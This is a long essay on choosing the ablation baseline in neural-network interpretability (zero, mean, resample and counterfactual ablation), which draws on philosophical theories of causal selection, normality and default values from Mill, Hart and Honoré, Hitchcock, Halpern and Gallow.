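# Causal selection, normality and default states as a basis for choosing the ablation baseline

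## Causal models, activations and what an ablation puts in their place

In an ablation, a researcher runs a neural network on some input, replaces the output of one of its parts with a different value, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures how much the final answer changes. If the answer gets much worse, the researcher concludes that the part mattered. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which internal computations produce a network's behaviour. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare it to lesion studies in neuroscience, where damage to a brain region shows up as a lost ability.

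Unlike a lesion, which removes tissue, an ablation in a network has to replace a part's output with another value, because the next step of the computation needs a number. The researcher has to choose that value to specify what would have happened otherwise, and so to say what the part did. Researchers commonly use zero, the part's average output, or its output on some other input. These choices can lead to different conclusions about what the same part does.

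Philosophers have a related problem in explaining causal selection, the way people single out one of the factors an outcome depended on as its cause. When a match starts a fire, people name the match as the cause and treat the oxygen as a background condition, even though the fire needed both. One family of theories explains this by normality. On these theories, causes are departures from the way things normally are, and oxygen is normally there. If the parts of a network also had a normal state, that state would be an obvious candidate for the value an ablation substitutes.

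### A forest fire in equations

Both problems fit into one formal language. A structural causal model is a set of variables together with equations that fix the value of each variable from the values of others. A computer scientist and a philosopher, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, explain it with a forest fire. Let $L$ be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if not, let $MD$ be 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and let $FF$ be 1 if the forest burns. If either source of fire is enough, the equation is

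$$FF = \max(L, MD).$$

If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, it is

$$FF = \min(L, MD).$$

Oxygen appears in neither equation. Halpern and Hitchcock could have given it a variable, but they treat it, along with the undergrowth and the dryness of the wood, as part of the conditions under which the equations hold. So the modeller does some of the sorting into causes and conditions when picking the variables, before anyone applies a theory of causation.

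The equations run in one direction only, like assignments in a computer program. A forest fire started by an unattended campfire does not make lightning strike. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. If an intervention stops the arsonist, so that $MD = 0$, the dry forest burns only if lightning strikes, and the wet forest does not burn. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) stresses that such results are objective, in that anyone can in principle check them.

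An outcome depends counterfactually on a variable if some intervention on that variable would have changed the outcome. Lawyers call this the but-for test. It is a first attempt at defining actual causation, the relation between one particular event and another that it caused. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts claims of actual causation, such as "the car's faulty brakes caused the accident", with general claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer".

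In the wet forest, the lightning and the match each pass the but-for test. In the dry forest neither does, because either one alone would still burn the trees. Yet few people would conclude that nothing caused the fire. The definition that Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl therefore applies the but-for test under a contingency, in which further interventions set other variables. If $MD$ is set to 0, the fire depends on the lightning. The counterfactual state that shows this dependence, here a forest with no lightning and no match, is called the witness. Further clauses require that the cause and effect both occurred and that the cause includes nothing unnecessary, such as a sneeze alongside the dropped match. They also restrict the contingencies, because an unrestricted choice could make almost anything look like a cause.

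Halpern's 2015 version tightens that restriction by letting other variables be frozen only at the values they actually had. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw isn't a cause under the plain but-for test. If we freeze the fact that Billy's rock never hit, the breakage does depend on Suzy's throw, but freezing variables at their actual values never makes it depend on Billy's. For the dry forest, the tighter rule has the odd consequence that the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each alone is only part of a cause.

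### Activations as variables

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds something to it. At a single token position, the update that *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives for one layer comes to

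$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + (z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_H) + n.$$

Here $r_{\text{old}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ are the stream before and after the layer, $z_1$ to $z_H$ are what the layer's $H$ attention heads add, and $n$ comes from the layer's MLP, a block of simple units called neurons. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

Attention heads move information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) breaks a head's work into steps. The head computes a "value" vector for each token from the stream, mixes those vectors according to how much the current position attends to each earlier one, multiplies the mixture by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream. A neuron is simpler. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function, such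 as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The forest fires are crude neurons. *What caused what?* (2017) points out that both are threshold units with two inputs, the dry forest an OR gate and the wet one an AND gate.

Each activation, the value that a head or neuron takes on a given input, is a variable with an equation that determines it. Geiger and colleagues write out a small network as a causal model in this way. A network is an easier case than a forest because researchers know all the equations, can set any variable exactly, and can rerun the same input as often as they like. They can therefore compute the answer to any counterfactual, but the equations don't determine which counterfactual to compute.

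In Halpern's formal statement of the but-for test, $X = x$ is a but-for cause of an effect if there is *some* other value $x'$ that would have undone the effect. Lightning either strikes or does not, so there is only one alternative to consider. But an attention head's output can take infinitely many values, and for almost any head with a route to the final answer, some sufficiently extreme value would spoil that answer. Read literally, the test would then make nearly every part of the network a cause of nearly everything it does, so a useful version has to specify the alternative value.

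The researcher also has to be clear about which variable is being set. In code, an attention layer usually stacks the results of all its heads and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix, which gives the same sum as before. Zeroing a head's slice of the stack before the multiplication removes that head, but it is easy to zero a slice of the same size afterwards by mistake, which removes part of the mixture of all heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares the two on a copying task in a model with 144 heads. The effects were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.057$), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

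A component is any part of the network whose activation researchers can replace: a head, an MLP block, a neuron, or a dictionary latent (a unit in a separately learned description of the activations). Researchers usually look beyond single components for a circuit, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes as a sparse subgraph of the network's computation that is responsible for a given behaviour. The five models in that paper's main experiments each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, so there are many components to search. A researcher shows that a circuit is necessary by ablating it and checking that the behaviour fails, and that it is sufficient by ablating everything else and checking that the behaviour survives. The sufficiency test fills most of the network with replacement values, so a poor choice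 of value can cause errors in many places.

### Four values for the slot

In the notation of *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), $A(x)$ is the activation of component $A$ on input $x$, and $M_A(x, v)$ is the output of the network $M$ on $x$ when an intervention sets $A$ to $v$. With no ablation, the output is $M_A(x, A(x))$. The ablation baseline is whatever replaces $A(x)$.

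Zero ablation computes

$$M_A(x, 0).$$

Zero-ablating a head deletes its term from the sum that makes up the residual stream, which probably explains much of the method's appeal. Li and Subramani use zero ablation for their main experiments, though they call zero an arbitrary value and see no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of one circuit in the language model GPT-2 small, reports that zero ablation gave noisy results.

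Mean ablation computes

$$M_A\big(x, \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}[A(X')]\big),$$

where the average runs over inputs $X'$ from some reference distribution $D$. It removes the information that varies within $D$ and keeps whatever is constant there. The GPT-2 circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For their averages, the researchers used prompts that share a sentence template but repeat no name. The grammar survives the averaging, and the fact that one name came up twice does not.

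Resample ablation computes

$$M_A(x, A(X')), \qquad X' \sim D,$$

with $X'$ a single input drawn at random, independently of $x$. Here the replacement is a value that the component really takes on some input. Because the draw is random, researchers average the results over many draws.

Counterfactual ablation computes

$$M_A(x, A(\pi(x))),$$

where $\pi$ turns each input into a partner that keeps most of it and drops the information the task turns on. For the sentence about Mary and John, the partner is the same sentence with other names, chosen at random. Many researchers call this activation patching, and they match the pairs closely: in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) the two prompts have equal token lengths and, where possible, different correct answers.

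Li and Janson draw a line between this last method and the other three. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total, meaning that the replacement carries no information about $x$. A counterfactual partner resembles $x$, so its activation may give away some of what the ablation should remove. (Their own proposal, optimal ablation, is also total and uses whichever constant harms the network's performance least.)

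### One head, several verdicts

Suppose a head in the Mary-and-John circuit raises the logit for "John". The head's output is a vector, but we will use a single number for how much it raises the logit. That number is 6 on this prompt, 5 on average over the reference prompts, 4 on a random other prompt, and 3 on the matched partner. The logit for "John" is 2 plus this number, and the logit for the rival answer, "Mary", is always 6.5.

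| Ablation | Head's output | Logit for "John" | Fall in logit | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 8 | – | John |
| Zero | 0 | 2 | 6 | Mary |
| Mean | 5 | 7 | 1 | John |
| Resample | 4 | 6 | 2 | Mary |
| Counterfactual | 3 | 5 | 3 | Mary |

Whether the head's output caused the network to answer "John" depends on the alternative. With the mean as the alternative it did not, since the answer stays the same, but with any of the other three it did. These results are consistent, because on the same prompt the head raised the logit by one point by giving 6 rather than 5, and by six points by giving 6 rather than 0. Repeated resampling would not settle whether the head caused the answer. The logit here is a plain sum, so the average fall over many draws would be 1, as with the mean, but the answer would still flip on some draws. After a nonlinear step, the average fall could also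 differ from the fall with the mean.

The choice of baseline can also reverse the ranking of components. Suppose a second head affects the logit in the same way and gives 3 on this prompt and 0 on average. The first head then has the larger effect under zero ablation (6 against 3) but the smaller one under mean ablation (1 against 3). Most studies average such effects over many inputs and make a claim about a component's role in a task, which is closer to "smoking causes lung cancer" than to a judgment about what caused one accident. They still have to choose a baseline, because every input in the average needs a replacement value.

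The first head's 5 points, which are there on an average prompt, could be compared to the oxygen in the story, and the extra 1 to the match. Mean ablation would then measure the effect of the match alone, and zero ablation the effect of the match and the oxygen together. No published work appears to derive a baseline from theories of causal selection in this way. Such a derivation would first have to show that one of the values in the table is the component's normal state, in roughly the sense of what philosophers call a default value, the value a variable has when nothing special happens. It would then have to show that being normal is a reason to use a value in an ablation. This second step could fail even if the first succeeds, because normality might affect only which causes people choose to mention and not what caused what.

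## Mill's equality of conditions and Hart and Honoré's reply

The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic argument that causal selection reflects only what people choose to mention. In *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843), he wanted a notion of cause that could support scientific inference, and took the cause of an event to be whatever that event invariably follows.

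Single factors rarely meet this standard. Suppose a person eats a certain dish and dies, and would have lived without eating it. People will tend to say that the dish caused the death, but someone else might eat the same dish and live. Death invariably follows only when the dish is combined with other conditions, such as a particular constitution, a particular state of health and perhaps even a certain state of the atmosphere. Mill calls the whole set of conditions the "real Cause". Every condition in it was equally indispensable, so he thinks we have no right, "philosophically speaking", to call one of them the cause and leave out the rest.

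Mill also explains why people still single out one condition as the cause. Eating the dish was an event, whereas the diner's constitution was a lasting state that might have been harmless for years. The eating completed the set of conditions and death followed directly, so the eating and the death seem more closely connected than they are. People also leave out conditions that are obvious. If a man slips on a ladder and dies, nobody mentions his weight, though it was as necessary to the fall as the slip. When a chairman's casting vote carries a measure, we may call the chairman the cause of all its effects to stress one person's responsibility, even though we don't believe that this vote did more than any other vote in favour.

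Mill argues that people do not consistently pick the last event before the effect as the cause, so a defender of selection could not turn the first of these explanations into a rule. When a stone thrown into water sinks, we can correctly say that it sank because of the earth, because it was close enough for the earth's attraction to prevail, or because it was heavier than an equal volume of water. None of these is an event. People also name absences as causes, as when they say that the enemy surprised an army because the sentinel was off his post.

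Mill calls this way of choosing "capricious" and takes it as the best evidence that the line between causes and conditions has no scientific basis. Fischer (2021), in *Actual Causation*, uses this argument to challenge defenders of selection to find the rules people actually follow and show that those rules are reasonable, since even a perfectly regular practice could be a bias.

### Every factor a cause

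Many later philosophers followed Mill, but where he held that only the whole set of conditions is strictly the cause, they held that each member of the set is equally a cause, which is now called the egalitarian view. David Lewis held in 1973 that one event causes another if the second depends counterfactually on the first, or if a chain of such dependences connects them. He knew that people pick out causes that are abnormal, under human control, or good or bad, but had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination". Ned Hall, whose 2004 discussion Fischer quotes, wrote that a complete list of a fire's causes has to include the oxygen and the dry wood, and that we leave them out only because they are not salient enough.

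On this view, an event has a long list of causes. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, give the example of an email, whose causes include the click on "send" but also the oxygen in the room, the Big Bang and the absence of a hungry lion. They nevertheless make a good case for the view, and their case is easiest to understand through a story that experimenters have often used. A receptionist keeps a supply of pens. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both do. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left. Most people agree that the professor caused the problem and disagree that the assistant did.

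Suppose the rule had been reversed and everything else had happened as before. We would presumably then pick the assistant as the cause. If these judgments are right about what caused the shortage, then an office rule can change its causes without changing anything that happened to the pens. Egalitarians find this hard to believe, and would rather say that the rule changed whom we blame.

A notion of cause that ignores such rules is also useful. A court may need to know which harms a defendant's negligence caused before it can decide whether the defendant is culpable, and a moral theory that judges acts by their consequences has to identify those consequences before judging the acts. Both would risk circular reasoning if norms partly determined what the causes were.

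### Hart and Honoré on the ordinary course of things

Courts can't set selection aside as Lewis did, because they have to distinguish the arsonist from the oxygen when they decide what caused a fire. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that judges select causes by the same principles that everyone uses in daily life, and tried to state them. On their account, as Lipton sets it out in *Causation Outside the Law* (1992), a factor that the effect depended on is a cause only if it is a voluntary human act or an abnormal condition. It must also be abnormal from the inquirer's point of view, and no later act or coincidence may stop it from counting as a cause.

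Voluntary acts have a special role in the search for causes, because the search stops when it reaches one. Acts done by mistake, by accident or under pressure do not count as voluntary. If A throws a lit cigarette into some bracken, and B deliberately pours petrol on the flames just as they are about to go out, then B caused the forest fire and A did not, even though the forest would have survived without A's cigarette.

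A condition is abnormal if it is not part of the "usual state or mode of operation of the thing under inquiry". After a train crash, the train's normal speed, weight and routine braking cannot be the cause, because they are also present when the train arrives safely. A cause has to make the difference between the accident and "things going on as usual".

What is usual depends on the situation under inquiry. Oxygen is a mere condition of a house fire, but it can be the cause of a fire in a laboratory that takes special precautions to keep it out. What is usual also depends on who is asking. An Indian peasant who takes the government's policy for granted may say that a drought caused a famine. The World Food authority expects droughts in such a climate and notices that other countries keep food reserves, so it says the cause was the government's failure to build them up. Similarly, a woman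 whose husband has a stomach ulcer may blame his indigestion on the parsnips he ate, since he always has the ulcer and seldom eats parsnips. His doctor, who sees many people eat parsnips without trouble, will blame the ulcer.

Rules can make an omission abnormal, which helps Hart and Honoré shorten some of the egalitarian's longer lists of causes. If the flowers die for want of water, they would have lived if anyone had watered them, including the Queen. Hart and Honoré can single out the gardener, because watering them was the gardener's duty. Habits can have a similar effect, as an example from Bebb and Beebee suggests. Jane eats lunch at her desk nine days out of ten, so her absence today is abnormal. But today she accepted an invitation to a café, and she is always away from her desk when she accepts an invitation, so among those days her absence is normal. Bebb and Beebee use the example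 to argue that statistical normality is no more independent of our inquiries than an office rule is, because somebody has to choose which days to count.

Fischer replies that selection can depend on context without being capricious. If most drivers break the speed limit and one of them causes an accident, a court will compare that driver's speed with the limit and give little weight to what most drivers do. Once investigators have chosen which population to count, what is statistically normal is an objective matter. Fischer also points out that critics have to resort to far-fetched counterexamples. To make oxygen look like the cause of a forest fire, the philosopher Hilary Putnam had to imagine visitors from Venus who find our atmosphere extraordinary.

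This seems a fair answer to the charge of caprice, though it leaves open whether the rules are reasonable. Fischer defends them on the grounds that selecting the abnormal helps us assign responsibility and find where an intervention would put things right. Woodward has developed a related account of why people select causes. If Fischer is right, selection is justified by what we use it for, and an inquiry with other aims may need other rules. Honoré's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats cause as a "multi-purpose tool" for predicting what will follow when certain conditions come together and for explaining what has already happened. Mill's full set of conditions suits prediction well, but it usually contains far more than people want from an explanation.

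### Rival ways of drawing the line

R. G. Collingwood proposed in 1938 that we select as the cause the factor we can control. This suits a doctor or an engineer, but it fits badly with cases such as blaming a fire on lightning, which we can't control. In a neural network, the criterion would not distinguish between components, since a researcher can set every one of them at will.

J. L. Mackie's 1974 proposal, which Fischer also describes, is closer to Hart and Honoré's. Mackie thought that a causal question comes with a causal field, a range of cases the speaker has in mind. Suppose Jones lights a cigarette in a flat with a gas leak, and the flat explodes. To ask for the cause is to ask what made the difference between this case and the cases in the field where nothing exploded. If the field is this block of flats as people normally live in it, lighting a cigarette belongs to the field and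 the gas leak does not, so the leak is the cause. Mackie doesn't explain how to choose the field, but his proposal makes clear that someone has to, which is easy to miss when we just call a condition normal.

Lipton goes further and argues that abnormality plays no independent role in causal selection. Many causes are normal, as when the sun warms a rock or an elderly person dies of pneumonia. On Lipton's account, we select a cause because it makes the effect significantly more likely and marks a difference between what happened and a contrasting case where the effect did not happen. Suppose Smith and Jones are both exposed to a disease. Jones, who was inoculated, stays well, and Smith, who was not, falls ill. Smith's lack of inoculation explains why Smith fell ill and Jones did not, even if hardly anyone gets inoculated and Jones's inoculation is therefore the abnormal condition.

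Lipton explains the famine in the same way. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than another, and the missing reserves explain why it came in India rather than in a country that had reserves. The two parties needn't disagree about what is normal, because they are asking about different contrasts.

I think Lipton is right about Smith and Jones, but that this takes less away from Hart and Honoré than it might seem.

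'Things going on as usual' is itself a contrast. Someone who asks only why a train crashed probably wants to know how this journey differed from ordinary ones. On this reading, normality is the default contrast, used only when the question doesn't name another.

### What the experiments can settle

The pen story comes from a 2008 experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser. It tested only 18 students, but many later studies have found the same pattern, including for events that are merely unusual. If ordinary people refuse to call the assistant's act a cause, then perhaps the ordinary concept of causation isn't egalitarian. Bebb and Beebee conclude that this evidence is "far from conclusive".

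An egalitarian can accept that people make these judgements but call them mistaken. Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe explain the judgements by saying that we readily imagine the professor obeying the rule but seldom imagine the assistant not taking a pen that assistants are allowed to take. They consider this a competent use of the concept of cause. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer accept this explanation but call the result a bias, so more data about the psychological mechanism wouldn't settle the disagreement.

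An egalitarian can also say that participants know both acts were causes, but are reluctant to say so because it would sound like blaming the assistant. The wording of the questions matters, because some studies asked for "the primary cause", which invites people to choose. Randolph Clarke and colleagues avoided this in 2015 by asking whether a driver who had broken no rule was "one of the causes" of a collision. They also reminded some participants that the collision had many causes. Norms still had a significant influence, although 38% agreed at least slightly that the law-abiding driver was a cause. But when Wesley Buckwalter let people answer that a computer had deleted some emails because two people were both logged on, more than 90% chose that answer rather than naming either person alone.

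Knobe and Fraser tested the point about conversation by asking separately what a witness should say and what the witness believes. Participants still favored the rule-breaker as the cause when asked about belief. This result is the hardest for egalitarians to explain, but the study was very small. A study by Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann favors the egalitarian view. In its scenario, two assistants spray a flower bed with different chemicals, one of which is forbidden, and the combination kills the plants. Participants who read a description gave the rule-breaker the higher causal rating, but those who saw slides showing what each chemical did alone and together rated the two assistants about equally.

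Bebb and Beebee also discuss a compromise proposed by Alex Kaiserman. He thinks causes work together like two people who hold hands to surround a tree. Neither surrounds it alone, and the one with longer arms may contribute more. Each factor is equally among the causes, as the egalitarian wants, but some may contribute more than others. This is close to Mill's original position, with degrees of contribution added.

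The outcome matters little for the choice of an ablation baseline. Even a decisive experiment would be evidence only about the ordinary concept of causation, and Bebb and Beebee note that someone could accept that this concept is selective and still think the egalitarian one better for some purposes. Interpretability researchers can use whichever concept answers their question.

### Components as causes or conditions

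On Mill's view, every component that the output depends on is equally a cause of it. A researcher may still rank components by how much they change the output, but may not dismiss any of them as background. Ranking is allowed because the size of a change is as objective as the change itself. This view counts against relying on mean ablation alone. Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit for the right answer on every prompt. Mean ablation replaces 5 with 5 and finds no effect, even if the network would fail without the head.

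The egalitarian view doesn't favour zero over other baselines. Mill asks what would have happened without the dish, and it is clear enough what that means. But a head always has some output, and zero is just one possible output. An egalitarian could instead state the alternative output as part of the claim. For the head in the earlier table, this gives one claim with the mean as the alternative and another with zero. Both are true whatever anyone considers normal.

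Hart and Honoré's view does favour a particular baseline. Voluntary acts have no obvious counterpart among attention heads, but a usual mode of operation might, and a head's average output over ordinary prompts is a natural first guess at it. The head that always adds 5 then counts as a mere condition, like the oxygen in a house fire. This makes sense when explaining why the network answered this prompt differently from others. But it leaves out part of how the network does the task at all, much as a rule that admits only abnormal causes would exclude the sun as a cause of rocks getting warm.

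The researcher also has to choose what counts as the ordinary course. The Mary-and-John study averaged over text with the same grammar, which made the grammar a standing condition, as the ulcer was for the wife. If the study had averaged over general text, that grammar would have been a departure from the usual, as the ulcer was for the doctor.

Lipton's objection applies here too. A researcher who asks why the network answered "John" rather than "Mary" has already specified a contrast. Counterfactual ablation provides that contrast by using the head's output on a prompt where "Mary" would be correct, whether or not that output is typical. So Hart and Honoré's account supports mean ablation most strongly when a researcher wants to know how one input differs from ordinary inputs and has no more specific alternative in mind.

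## Default and deviant values in causal models

A structural causal model doesn't represent Hart and Honoré's "usual state", because its equations treat expected and unexpected values of a variable alike. The philosopher Peter Menzies objected in 2004 that David Lewis's theory can't separate causes from background conditions because it relies on counterfactuals alone. Baltimore (2011) quotes his example, which is again an unwatered plant. Menzies finds it absurd to call everyone's failure to water the plant a cause of its death.

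An egalitarian can accept all those causes and say that we mention only the gardener. That reply covers only factors that the outcome depended on. In other cases, the outcome depended on neither of two factors, yet people call one of them a cause in one story and deny that the corresponding factor is a cause in another story with the same equations.

### One equation for a window and a cup of coffee

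McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, sets out such a pair. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a window. This time the rocks arrive together, and either one would have been enough to break the glass. Let $X$ be 1 if Suzy throws, $Y$ be 1 if Billy throws, and $Z$ be 1 if the window shatters. Then

$$Z = \max(X, Y),$$

which is the equation of the dry forest, and all three variables equal 1.

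Now suppose an assassin plans to poison a king's morning coffee but decides not to at the last minute. A bodyguard, who compulsively adds an antidote every morning, has already done so today. The king drinks the coffee and survives. Let $X$ be 1 if the assassin does *not* add poison, $Y$ be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and $Z$ be 1 if the king survives. The king dies only if there is poison and no antidote, so again $Z = \max(X, Y)$, and again all three variables equal 1.

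| $X$ | $Y$ | $Z$ | Window | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Both throw, it breaks (actual) | No poison, antidote, he lives (actual) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Only Billy throws, it breaks | Poison, antidote, he lives |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Only Suzy throws, it breaks | No poison, no antidote, he lives |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nobody throws, it stays whole | Poison, no antidote, he dies |

Billy's throw and the antidote are both represented by $Y = 1$. Most people would call Billy's throw a cause of the shattering, though Lewis said he had no clear intuition about such cases. It seems much clearer that the antidote did not cause the king to survive, because there was no poison for it to counteract. The coffee story goes back to Eric Hiddleston (2005) and is usually called bogus prevention. The general difficulty, known as the problem of isomorphism, is that two cases can share the same structural equations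 but elicit different judgements about what caused what. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Menzies calls such pairs "counterfactual isomorphs".

A definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must treat Billy and the bodyguard alike. Under the but-for test, neither made a difference. If we allow the contingency $X = 0$, both did, because Billy's throw determines the outcome when Suzy doesn't throw, as the antidote does when the coffee is poisoned. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, each is part of a joint cause, so the assassin's restraint and the antidote together caused the king to live.

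The two stories have the same structure however we code their variables, because swapping a variable's zeros and ones changes no counterfactual. Scoring "no poison" as 1 is odd, and scoring poison as 1 instead makes the equation look different. The coding seems to matter because we tend to write 0 for nothing happening and 1 for something happening, but a reader who relies on that convention is using information the equations don't contain.

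Nor is the coffee a lone oddity. Gallow (2022), in *How to Trace a Causal Process*, begins with a British agent who gives poison to a president's chef. An American agent sees this and abandons a plan to use explosives, and the president dies of the poison. With $M$ for the British agent's act, $P$ for poisoned food, $E$ for an explosion and $D$ for the death, the equations are

$$P = M, \qquad E = 1 - M, \qquad D = \max(P, E).$$

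The British agent caused the president's death, even though the president would have died anyway. In a second case, a tornado approaches a farm and Aunt Em runs to the storm cellar. The tornado destroys her house, but she survives. If $M$ now represents the tornado, $P$ her being in the cellar, $E$ the house still standing and $D$ her survival, every equation and value stays the same as in the first case, yet she survived in spite of the tornado.

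Ned Hall found the same pattern in 2007 in what he calls a short circuit, where one event both creates a threat and cancels it. For example, if a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it coming and jumps aside, the boulder does not cause him to survive.

### Adding defaults to the model

*Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock, 2007) breaks the tie by marking some values of each variable as defaults and the rest as deviant. A default value is the one we would expect if we knew of no intervening cause. More specifically, it represents a state that persists by itself once a system is in it. By default, nobody adds anything to the coffee and the king stays alive.

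Hitchcock then adapts an old idea, which he finds almost stated in Mill: "From nothing, from a mere negation, no consequences can proceed." In Hitchcock's version, a variable should take a default value if all the variables that feed into it do. He uses this condition to find the cases in which we can trust the but-for test, and doesn't require every model to meet it.

When a candidate cause acts directly on its effect, we can set the candidate to its default, leave everything else as it actually was, and check whether the effect takes its default value. If it does, Hitchcock calls the causal network between the two self-contained, and the but-for test determines whether the candidate is a cause. If it doesn't, some factor outside the network is interfering, and the but-for test may give the wrong result.

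In the coffee story, the king would have lived even without the antidote. Being alive is his default state, so the network is self-contained, and the antidote is not a cause because his survival did not depend on it. In the window story, Suzy's rock would still have broken the window if Billy had not thrown. A broken window is deviant, so that network is not self-contained, and Hitchcock falls back on a definition with contingencies, which counts Billy's throw as a cause. The same equation gives two verdicts because $Z = 1$ is a default in the coffee story and deviant in the window story.

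The method also covers background conditions. Suppose an assassin poisons a victim, and the poison kills only because the victim's digestion carries it into the blood. Working digestion is a default, even though it is an active process rather than an absence. The death depends on digestion only because of the poison, which Hitchcock calls parasitic dependence. He declines to say whether this is real causation, so Mill could accept his description of the case, and so could Hart and Honoré.

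Defaults do not remove every difficulty. Suppose the coffee really is poisoned and two bodyguards each add enough antidote to neutralise it. Either dose alone would have saved the victim, so each network is self-contained, the but-for test fails, and neither bodyguard gets any credit. Hitchcock admits that this may seem counterintuitive. He suggests that a finer model could include the state of the coffee after each dose, in which case whoever added the antidote first saved the victim. Neural networks with backup components could raise the same difficulty, and there may be no first component to credit.

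Hall and Menzies use defaults in related ways. Hall lets the modeller return some variables to their defaults before asking whether the effect depends on the candidate cause. Menzies compares what happened with how a system of that kind would normally have run.

Gallow instead traces causal processes through chains of consequences, and one of his two ways to do this is to follow all the deviant consequences of an event and no others. The British agent's act has one immediate deviant consequence, the poisoned food, because the other agent's inaction is a default. If we undo the poisoning and leave the explosives unlit, the president lives, so the chain reaches the death. The tornado has two deviant consequences, Aunt Em in the cellar and the house in ruins, so we have to follow both. If we undo both, she survives in an intact house, so the chain does not reach her survival.

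An earlier draft, *Causation, Production, and Dependence* (Gallow, 2018), adds a requirement relevant to neural networks. Adding or removing an inessential variable between $C$ and $E$ should not change whether a theory counts $C$ as a cause of $E$. Gallow argues that earlier theories do not meet this requirement. Interpretability researchers would want a theory that does, because one researcher may model a whole attention layer as a single variable while another models every head in it.

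Gallow's case for defaults rests on the isomorphic stories, and marking defaults does not by itself make verdicts stable across models. The simplest theory that uses defaults says that a cause produces its effect through an unbroken chain of deviant values. If a variable added to the middle of the chain takes its default value, the chain breaks. Gallow therefore weakens this notion of production until such additions no longer change the verdict. On this view, a theory that gives the same answer across models needs defaults because it also has to get the isomorphic stories right.

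Nappo (2016) argues in *Causal Models and Default* that adding a ranking of normal and abnormal states to structural equations does not solve the problem it is meant to solve. McDonald would require more detailed models of the two stories instead of a ranking.

### Five sources of a default

Gallow concedes that a theory with defaults is incomplete until it explains which values are defaults without relying on its own causal verdicts. The 2018 draft can postpone this explanation because its examples are diagrams of idealised neurons, each of which stays dormant unless another neuron stimulates it. The default is less clear for neurons in a language model. The literature contains at least five answers to the question of which values are defaults, and they do not always agree.

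The simplest account is that a default is the absence of an event. As a rough test, Gallow asks whether it feels natural to describe the value by saying that nothing happened. This explains why the absence of poison is a default, but not why working digestion is one.

Alternatively, the default may be the system's initial state. When Jesus raises Lazarus, the default is that Lazarus stays dead, because he was dead at the start of the story. Hitchcock calls a variable inertial if its default is the value it had a moment earlier.

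A system's default can also be defined as what it does, under the laws that govern it, when nothing disturbs it. In Aristotle's physics an undisturbed object comes to rest, and in Newton's it keeps its velocity. According to Hitchcock, Maudlin (2004) argues that laws should help determine which states are defaults. Hitchcock also allows everyday theories to do so, so the default can vary with the level of description. In folk biology a person stays alive unless something kills them, but a physiologist, who knows how much work it takes to stay alive, might treat death as the default.

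The remaining standards are statistical typicality and rules. In a passage McDonald quotes, Halpern and Hitchcock say that normality can cover statistics, prototypes, social conventions and moral obligations, and that all of these matter for causation. A related standard is proper function, the job a part is supposed to do. McDonald objects that someone would then have to say which standards count and how to weigh them when they conflict.

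Different criteria for choosing defaults do conflict, and the choice can change a causal verdict. Suppose Suzy and Billy break a window every day. If the default is what usually happens, then the defaults are that each of them throws and the window breaks. When Billy's throw takes its default value, so does the window, which makes the network self-contained by Hitchcock's procedure. Since Suzy's rock would have broken the window anyway, Billy's throw no longer counts as a cause.

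### From defaults to ablation baselines

None of these philosophers was writing about ablation, but we can ask which baseline each kind of default would recommend for a component.

| Source of the default | Attention head | Neuron | What is awkward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of an event | Zero: the head adds nothing to the residual stream | Zero: the neuron does not fire | A head computes an output on every input, and zero may be a value it never takes |
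| State at a starting time | Its output at an earlier token position, or before training | The same | A forward pass computes each activation once, so there is no earlier state to persist |
| Undisturbed course | Its actual output on this input | The same | Replacing a value with itself ablates nothing |
| Statistical typicality | The mean, or a draw from other inputs | The mean, or the most common value, which may be near zero | Someone has to choose the inputs, and the mean may not be a common value |
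| Rule or proper function | Its output on a prompt where its job does not arise | The same | The researcher must already know the job, which is often what the ablation is meant to reveal |

The rows for starting states and undisturbed courses fit a network least well, although they come closest to Hitchcock's own definition. His defaults are states that persist over time, but a network computing one forward pass has no resting state to return to. Its layers run in a fixed order, each computing its output from what came before, and then the pass ends. Without interference, a head would have produced the same output it did produce.

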